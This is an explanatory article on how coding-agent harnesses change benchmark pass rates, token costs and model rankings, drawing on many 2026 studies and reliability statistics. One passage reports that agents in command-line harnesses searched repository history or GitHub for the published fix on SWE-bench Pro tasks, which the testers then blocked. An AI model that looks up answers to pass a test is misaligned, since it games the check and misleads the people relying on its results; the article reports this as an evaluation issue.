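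HarnessTax, by researchers at UC Berkeley and the company Arena, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, a minimal harness with four tools, on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of repair tasks. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that the harness changed pass rates by only a few points. Some models had little room to differ on the SWE-bench tasks, where the best pairing of model and harness succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts.

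The largest task set is in Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Inkling scored 7.5 points higher with OpenCode than with Pi, a gap far larger than chance would explain. It solved 66 tasks with OpenCode that it failed with Pi, and 18 with Pi that it failed with OpenCode.

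Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in outcomes among its sources. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%, and most of the rest was variation from one attempt to the next. The 0.3% understates the harness's importance because the calculation concerns whether a single attempt succeeds, which depends mostly on the difficulty of the task and on luck. Even Inkling's gap between Pi and OpenCode, taken alone, would account for only about 1.3% of the variation across those two sets of results.

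Variance also squares the gaps between scores, so although the model's share of the variance is nine times the harness's, the models differed by about three times as many points as the harnesses. Sun and colleagues found roughly the same ratio on *Agents' Last Exam*. The harness-by-model interaction accounted for 0.36% of the variance, slightly more than the average effect of the harness, so here too, which harness did better depended on the model.

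Luck affects the result of a user's single job more than it affects a benchmark score, which averages over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a machine-learning program that predicts flight delays, then scored the finished program on flights the agents had never seen. They paired three harnesses (Pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

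Scores varied more between repeated runs of the same pairing than between the averages of different pairings. On the accuracy measure, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. For scale, the starting program scored about 0.71 and the best result that obeyed the rules scored 0.77. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the harness differences would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

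### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A harness also changes from one release to the next, and a user who notices worse results may blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with one fixed model. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend over the releases. It ranged from 23% to 39%, with the highest rate coming from one of the earliest releases. Token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

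Some of the 35 releases were probably better than others, even though the later ones weren't better overall. Two runs of one release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, close to the flip rate that Liu and Han found. Half the flip rate gives the variance of a single trial due to luck, and each release had 100 trials, so the standard deviation of its score due to luck is √(0.0615/100), or about 2.5 points. If all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst scores would typically be about 10 points apart, but the actual gap was 16 points.

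Individual updates clearly affected token use. Version 0.1.5, published a day after 0.1.4, had rewritten search tools and presented tool output in a new way. The pass rate stayed at 26%, while token use rose by 52%. The update had passed all of the project's automatic tests, which check whether the software works but not how many tokens an agent uses.

### What the harness does to cost

Cost is where harnesses differ most, but by how much depends on the model. Liu and Han priced every trial from its own token counts, at the vendor's list prices:

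| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81, 2.09 yuan | 0.97, 1.06 yuan | 0.56, 0.52 yuan | 3.2 and 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86, 2.42 yuan | 4.13, 3.20 yuan | 2.41, 1.63 yuan | 1.7 and 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.31 yuan | 0.35 yuan | 0.41 yuan | 1.3 |
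| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.143 yuan | 0.148 yuan | 0.147 yuan | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

Entries with two values show a run and its rerun. For GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, the three harnesses ranked in the same order both times. So cost differences are much easier to measure than differences in pass rate.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent about 75,000 tokens per call over 88 calls, while OpenCode sent 35,000 over 55 calls. Claude Code has longer fixed text and also appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the history. With this model, it didn't compact the history until it reached about 168,000 tokens, compared with 78,000 in OpenCode. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode solved 36, but this difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

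Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That figure is probably mostly an accounting error. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's count works out to about 13,500 tokens per trial, or 750 per turn over 18 turns, which is less than the fixed text mini-SWE-agent sends with every call. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out most of the history that the harness resends each turn. Vats and Golev take the number from Goose's own total and name differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals they calculated by the same method, differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

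In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. HarnessTax likewise found that the harness affected cost much more than pass rate.

The bill also depends on caching, because providers discount repeated text only when they serve it from a cache. In a comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices. Most of that gap came from a difference in how much of the input the provider served from its cache. *Harbor-Index*, which tests agents on a mix of tasks from many benchmarks, reports the same caching problem when open models run in Claude Code through the reseller OpenRouter. A harness can therefore look expensive because of how it connects to a particular provider, and may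 be much cheaper with another.

### Why other published gaps are larger

Reruns don't explain away every large gap. Bjarnason and colleagues were studying luck, but their ten-run averages also contain a very large difference between harnesses. They used nano-agent, a minimal harness of their own, and R2E-Gym, a research harness with more features. The table shows the average pass rates at each model's normal temperature:

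| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% | R2E-Gym ahead by 7.5 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% | R2E-Gym ahead by 3.0 points |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% | nano-agent ahead by 28.6 points |

The 28.6-point difference is many times the spread between reruns. The limit on tool calls, which was 500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym, probably contributed to it, though Bjarnason and colleagues didn't test this. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have raised its score there. Across the three models, nano-agent scores 6 points higher on average, but no single model's difference is close to 6.

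The controlled studies also use better harnesses than many of those behind the large published gaps, so they can't show how much a poor harness would lower a score. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are widely used, and their developers have improved them for a long time. The SWE-bench submissions include early versions of harnesses, and one harness's score rose 23 points as its developers worked on it.

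Controlled studies also remove setup faults that other comparisons may leave in. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, and the download fails without web access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode's score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 11 points lower on the hard tasks and about 2 points lower on the larger set. A tester who missed the failed download would have mistaken this drop for a weakness of the harness. Gaps can remain even when every harness is connected properly. Zheng and colleagues used full adapters throughout and still found a 12.5-point gap between the best and worst of five harnesses with GLM 5.1, a fairly strong model.

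Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 offers some evidence that this isn't only because their scores are near the maximum. On its 51 hardest tasks, which left more room for scores to differ, GLM-5.3 solved 43, 44 and 44 in the three harnesses, and Kimi K3 solved 45, 41 and 45. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 29, 21 and 32.

### What these studies leave open

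For well-built harnesses on repair tasks, the evidence supports a typical effect of a few points, not zero, with larger effects for particular pairings. The studies with 45 or 50 tasks could easily miss a true gap of 10 points for a single model. HarnessTax reduces the effect of luck by attempting each task three times, but its 30 tasks are still a small sample of a benchmark. Even with 445 tasks, one run per harness can't reliably detect a gap of 3 points, which is as large as many of the gains developers advertise.

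Liu and Han tested only one frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, in all three harnesses, and reran it only in Claude Code. Most of the other evidence concerns cheaper or open-weight models on software repair. None of these studies covers web research, where the choice of context management alone raised some scores by 9 to 19 points.

Small effects could also add up over a long project. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on chains of 20 programming requests, where each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. On average, the models completed 95% of the requests when given each on its own, but only 51% of the chains. Agents rarely noticed their own mistakes, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

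The main test ran every model in mini-SWE-agent, so it doesn't show how much the harness matters, but its chains of 20 requests illustrate how a small difference could grow. If each request has a 3% chance of failing, an agent completes all 20 without a failure 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). At 4%, that drops to 44%. A difference between harnesses of one failure per hundred requests would be too small to detect in nearly every study described here, yet it would reduce the share of chains completed without a failure by 10 percentage points.

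## Does the choice of harness change which model ranks first?

Changing the harness can change which model ranks first, but only if it helps some models more than others. If a new harness adds 9 points to every model's score, the order stays the same. A harness-by-model interaction, in which the gain depends on the model, can reverse the order. The scores in this table are invented:

| Invented scores | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
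|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% |
| Model B | 50% | 66% |

Model A scores 2 points higher in harness 2 than in harness 1, and model B scores 16 points higher, an average gain of 9 points. Because model B gains more, model A goes from leading by 10 points in harness 1 to trailing by 4 in harness 2.

An interaction doesn't always reverse the order. Suppose model B scored 10 points lower in both harnesses, at 40% and 56%. Model A would then lead by 20 points in one harness and 6 in the other. The lead would still shrink by 14 points, so the interaction would be just as large, but model A would rank first in both harnesses. With two models and two harnesses, the order reverses only if the lead changes by more than twice its average size. In the table, the lead averages 3 points and changes by 14, which is enough to reverse the order.

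The interaction between model and harness was significant in six of the nine tests in the SWE-bench audit. Such an interaction can change the size of a model's lead without changing which model ranks first. In Liu and Han's results, OpenCode lowered the score of Qwen3.8-27B but not that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so DeepSeek's lead on the larger task set was about 3 points in mini-SWE-agent and about 13 in OpenCode.

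### Models that trade places

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also ran Claude and GPT in their native harnesses. Two of the strongest models traded places on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 points |
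| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 points |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |
| Native (Claude Code, Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 points |

Claude ranks first when the models are all tested with OpenHands, but GPT ranks first with every other harness in the table and when the models are compared by their best scores.

Each score comes from one run, so luck could explain some of these leads. In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. This difference is not significant even in the case most favorable to Claude, where the models' results differed on only five tasks and Claude solved all five (p = 2/32, or 0.06). In Pi, GPT solved 38 tasks and Claude solved 19, a difference that is significant (p below 0.02) regardless of which tasks each model solved. The data are therefore clear evidence that the size of the gap depends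 on the harness, but weaker evidence that the harness changes which model ranks first.

Judging from the session records, the gap may change because of time limits on shell commands. Pi's shell has no default limit, so a command that never finishes can use up the whole trial. This happened in 34 Pi trials across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, which protected it from this problem.

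Another model, Kimi K3, often repeated an edit call that was missing a required field. OpenHands ends a trial after several identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's trials this way. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. On Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi scored 11.1% in OpenHands and 28.6% in openJiuwen.

A harness can determine whether a model recovers from an error. In a task on moving text within an image, Kimi made the same mistake in both Pi and openJiuwen: it started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit. In Pi, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline and the trial failed. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error, and Kimi then diagnosed the problem and solved the task.

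Some of the apparent interaction may come from API provider errors, which cut off replies in 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi trials on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues counted these trials as failures, reasoning that a robust harness would have recovered.

*When Agents Fail* reports averages over four runs, so luck plays a smaller part in its scores. Two of its models trade places on 45 SWE-bench tasks, and trade places in the opposite direction on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks that require planning over a long context:

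| Benchmark and model | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| SWE-bench, MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| LOCA-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 50.7% | 31.0% |
| LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 | 87.0% | 21.0% |

MiniMax does far better in OpenCode on the repair tasks and far better in Codex on the planning tasks, so neither benchmark alone shows that one of these harnesses suits MiniMax better in general. DeepSeek leads in Codex on the repair tasks by only 10 of 180 trials, so the evidence for that half of the reversal is again weaker.

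### How generalizability theory measures reliability

Examples show that a ranking can reverse, but they don't show how reliable a typical ranking is. Researchers can estimate that reliability with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, by working out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first if the harness suits one model better than the others. A harness that lowers every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Testing on more tasks with the same harness won't remove a model's advantage, but adding other harnesses will reduce it, because their biases partly cancel out.

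The theory defines reliability as the share of variance that answers the question asked:

reliability = wanted variance / (wanted variance + unwanted variance that can change the order)

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to agent leaderboards. If the question is which model is best, their formula is:

Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/nᵢ + σ²(MA)/nₐ + σ²(IMA,e)/(nᵢ × nₐ)]

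- Eρ² is the reliability of the model ranking, from 0 to 1.
- σ²(M) is the variance between models, after averaging over tasks and harnesses.
- σ²(IM) is the variance from the model-by-task interaction: some models do unusually well on certain tasks. The I stands for "item", meaning a task.
- σ²(MA) is the variance from the harness-by-model interaction. The A stands for the agent's harness.
- σ²(IMA,e) is everything left over, including chance and effects specific to one model, harness and task.
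- nᵢ is the number of tasks and nₐ is the number of harnesses.

The formula leaves out task difficulty, the average quality of the harnesses, and any tendency of a harness to suit certain tasks. These affect every model equally as long as all the models attempt the same tasks in the same harnesses.

Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of solving a task. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance, and a log-odds of 1 means about 73%. On this scale, the leftover variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

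As the number of tasks grows, every term divided by nᵢ shrinks toward zero. With infinitely many tasks, only the harness-by-model interaction is left in the way:

limit of Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MA)/nₐ]

If the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5, the limit on reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67, with one harness and 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86, with three. If the values follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen pair of models is in the right order about 80% of the time at a reliability of 0.67 and about 88% of the time at 0.86.

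By the same arithmetic, splitting a fixed number of trials per model across several harnesses can give higher reliability than running them all in one. If we also assume that the model-by-task variance is 1, running 150 tasks in one harness gives a reliability of 0.65, while running 50 tasks in each of three harnesses gives 0.83.

If the tester instead wants to know which combination of model and harness is best, the differences between harnesses and the interaction between model and harness both count as variance the test is meant to measure. The only remaining noise terms are divided by the number of tasks, so the tester can bring the reliability as close to 1 as they like by adding tasks.

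### Reliability on 22 benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many models in more than one harness. All the results for individual benchmarks are from these nine. The other 13 come from Harbor-Index, which has too few tasks per benchmark for separate estimates, so the researchers used them only in an analysis that pools the benchmarks.

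The table shows the main estimates for the nine benchmarks. A model at two reasoning levels counts as two models.

| Benchmark | Models | Harnesses | Model-harness pairs | Reliability for ranking systems | Reliability for ranking models | Limit with infinite tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
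| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems (a model combined with a harness), but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy even if it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

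Adding tasks would barely help to rank the models. The largest possible gain is 0.097 on tau-bench Airline and 0.005 on Online Mind2Web. The variances that Hardy and colleagues report fit these limits only if nₐ is 1, so the limits describe a ranking made in a single harness. By the same formula, using three harnesses would raise the limit from 0.67 to about 0.86 on tau-bench Airline, as in the worked example, and from 0.33 to about 0.59 on GAIA.

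Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the models' results under two randomly chosen harnesses agree when the tasks are the same. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

The difference between these two benchmarks comes mostly from the models tested. The harness-by-model interaction accounts for 2.9% of the variation on Online Mind2Web and 1.6% on CORE-Bench Hard, a small difference, while lasting differences between models account for 0.9% and 11.3%, respectively. The models tested on Online Mind2Web perform so similarly that even a modest interaction can reorder them. A benchmark that ranks one group of models unreliably could rank a more varied group reliably.

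All these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. Six of the nine benchmarks had two harnesses and the other three had three, which is very little evidence about harnesses in general. The harnesses also aren't a random sample. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one designed for that benchmark, which may produce larger interactions than pairing two similar harnesses would.

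Two of the benchmarks tested very few models in both harnesses. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, had 13 models and 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. One or two models are too few to show much about the interaction between model and harness, and the estimates for these benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical assumptions.

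*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had the same difficulty with tests of model safety. Using five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks, it estimated the ranking's reliability at 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very good.

The pooled analysis helps explain why MiniMax's best harness changed with the benchmark. On the nine Princeton benchmarks, the variance between models was about 0.61. The part of the harness-by-model interaction that carried over between benchmarks was about 0.13, and the part specific to a single benchmark was about 0.30. These figures are also imprecise, but they fit Li and colleagues' results, in which only one of the five models, Kimi, did best in the same harness on all three benchmarks.

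Interactions specific to one benchmark partly cancel out when a tester uses several. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The pooled Harbor-Index data show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues also compared their pooled model ranking with four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1. Tau averaged 0.79 for the pooled ranking and 0.46 for a ranking based on the simple average of benchmark scores. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the improvement could be due to chance.

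### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Leaderboards don't test every model in every harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested every combination of five models and three harnesses, running each combination three times on the same 139 questions. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The first harness used ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model took turns as a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the answer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a fresh session.

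Starace tested for an interaction by comparing two statistical models of the results. In one, switching harnesses changes the log-odds of success by the same amount for every AI model, while in the other the change can differ between AI models. Without an interaction, the test statistic would average about 8. It was 83, 122 or 81, depending on how the analysis treated trials affected by a technical fault, and p was below 0.0001 each time.

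These values probably overstate the evidence, because the analysis accounts for some questions being harder overall, but not for some being consistently harder for particular models. It therefore treats a model's three attempts at a question as more independent than they are. But even a third of the smallest value, 27, would give a p-value below 0.001.

The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, with the faulty trials left out:

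| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

A different model ranks first in each harness. In ReAct, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 21 points, far more than chance would explain. The top three models' scores are much closer in the other two harnesses, and their intervals overlap, so the winners there are uncertain.

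The ReAct harness also differed in its tools, with a web browser instead of the others' search tool and no text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore combine the effects of the loop and the tools. The other two harnesses had identical tools, but the effect of switching between them still depended on the model. Moving from the second harness to the third lowered Claude Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, and both changes are statistically significant.

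The technical fault affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's API returned an error code that its software library didn't recognize, which ended 314 trials, all in the second and third harnesses. If these trials count as failures, Claude Opus drops from 83.7% to 69.8% in the second harness and GPT-5.5 ranks first. However, leaving them out may overstate the Claude models' scores, because the fault occurred after compaction had removed web addresses from the history and so probably affected long trials on hard questions more than others.

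Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, as several of the repair studies suggest. With the faulty trials left out, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A better harness may therefore help a strong model mainly on hard work, although the gaps for Sonnet and Opus on the harder questions involve ReAct, which has different tools.

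Rankings on compliance with rules can also change. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about bank conduct. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model in a harness with a reviewer, at 93.6%, but the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. This is weaker evidence than Starace's because the test for an interaction gave p = 0.07 and neighboring models had overlapping intervals.

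### Close models and distant ones

Reversals may be uncommon between models that differ widely in ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks and found that a new harness changed the scores but left the order of the models roughly the same. It suggests this is because it is hard to design a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one, and because most harnesses aren't built around a particular model.

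This result is compatible with the reversals. In a comparison of dozens of models, most pairs are far enough apart to keep their order even if the harness changes the gap by 10 points. The top models are usually much closer together. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, Inkling finished last by at least 4 points in all three harnesses, but Kimi K3 finished ahead of GLM-5.3 in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and 0.6 points behind it in Pi.

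## Why do developers' scores differ from independent ones?

A developer usually tests its own model in a setup chosen for that model, while an independent tester runs many models in one setup. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two harnesses on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Its results make it possible to divide the gap between the two kinds of score. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives pass rates in Terminus 2, a common harness with only a command line, and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's native harness, beside the scores that OpenAI reported:

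| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI | Reported by OpenAI | Closed by using Codex | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 12.4 points | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 14.7 points | 0.3 points |

Switching to Codex closes 58% of the gap for the largest model, 77% for mini and 98% for nano. Some of the remaining gap could be due to chance. If two runs have different outcomes on 14% of the tasks, about the rate Liu and Han found on repair tasks, chance alone makes their scores differ by more than 2.7 points one time in twenty. Nano also scored higher than mini in CAIS's Codex runs, the reverse of OpenAI's order.

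The remaining gap could also come from agents having access to the answers. CAIS found agents in command-line harnesses searching the repository's history or GitHub for the published fix, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. If OpenAI's runs left either route open, that would raise its scores somewhat.

For Claude, the independent score is about the same as the developer's or higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, while Anthropic reported 53.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, while Anthropic reported 51.6%. CAIS lists no run of either model in Claude Code, so these gaps can't be divided in the same way. Claude Code might have added nothing, or some other difference might have offset the points it added.

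Which company leads depends on which scores a reader compares. By the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points. When both models run in Terminus 2, GPT-5.4 trails by 6.2 points. Even when GPT-5.4 is run in Codex, it trails Claude in Terminus 2 by 2.0 points.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Like the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, these probably narrow the score gaps between harnesses.

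Epoch AI found that developers' scores match independent ones on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that needs no tools. Developers therefore don't seem to inflate scores in general, and the differences on agent benchmarks probably come mostly from how each side runs the agent.

### Epoch AI's upgrade

An independent score can be too low because the tester's own setup is poor. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI introduced a new harness, new environments and new token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and reran key models. Epoch AI reported in its changelog that performance improved significantly, but gave no before-and-after scores. Even those scores wouldn't show how much the harness contributed, because all three changed at once.

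The new harness is still a simple loop. It gives the model bash, a text editor modeled on Anthropic's and a patch tool modeled on OpenAI's. After each turn, it shows the model how many tokens it has left. Part of the improvement may come from fixing the tool-calling failures that Brand and Denain had noticed in the old harness.

A day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added OpenAI's native patch and shell tools for OpenAI's newer models. It also began to publish some results from Claude Code and Codex. These changes moved the independent setup closer to the developers' setups, but models no longer all have the same tools.

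The best-known figures about the upgrade compare an independent score with a developer's, rather than scores from before and after it, so they don't measure its effect. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* gives GPT-5.1 68% in Epoch AI's harness and 76.3% as reported by OpenAI. Epoch AI also lists GPT-5.2 at 74% and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 24, 2025, at 77%. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* quotes the higher figures in circulation for those two models, 80.0% and 80.9%.

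| Model | Epoch AI | Developer-reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 76.3% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 80.0% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 80.9% | 3.9 points |

The gu-log post attributes the whole 8.3-point gap to the harness. This is plausible but unproven, because the tasks, limits and environments may also have differed. As in the CAIS table, the gap is larger for the GPT models than for Claude.

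### Do models do best in their native harness?

The CAIS results for GPT-5.4 fit the common belief that a model does best in its own developer's harness, but direct tests of this belief give mixed results.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared each of two models in its native harness and in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with any provider's models. The tasks were private, to rule out memorized answers. Some came from four company codebases, and the rest were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Arjmandi first ran each model once on all 256 tasks in its native harness. The main test used 80 of these tasks: all 24 that only one model had solved, 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Each pairing of model and harness attempted these 80 tasks twice.

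| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Native lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither native harness had a detectable advantage on average, although the intervals leave room for one of about 7 points.

The result also depends on how Arjmandi scored trials that ran out of time. After 20 minutes, the runner stopped the agent and graded whatever patch existed. Claude Opus 4.8 hit this limit in 32 of 160 trials in deepagents but in only one in its native harness. Eleven of those 32 trials still passed. An early planning document called for counting timeouts as failures. Under that rule, each model's native harness would lead, by about 6 points with Opus 4.8 and 3 points with GPT-5.5, though both leads could still be due to chance.

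The average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. The native harness trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks from company codebases but led by 23.7 points on the 19 contest problems. By these figures, it would lead overall on any set with more than about 28% contest problems, and Arjmandi's had 24%. A test of whether the harness effect differs between the two kinds of task gave p = 0.003. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, and treats the pattern as something for a new study to check. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem with both harnesses and scored about the same with each on the rest.

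Arjmandi also estimated that, at list prices, deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as the native harness with GPT-5.5, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8. The first version of the paper gave much higher ratios because its software counted cached tokens twice for deepagents but not for the native harnesses. Many Opus trials ended without a usage record, so it is still unclear which harness cost more with that model.

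METR, an independent evaluator, reached a similar result on longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, METR's simple loop. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which subagents propose several actions and others rate them before the agent carries one out. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second leans in Triframe's favor.

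METR took some care to be fair to the native harnesses. It inspected tasks on which they had done much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those answers. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. However, early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR was comparing each native harness with the better of its own two for that model.

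One reason a popular product might not score higher on a benchmark is that nobody corrects the agent as it works, as people normally do when they use Claude Code and Codex interactively. In the session records, for example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many trials by offering further help to a user who wasn't there.

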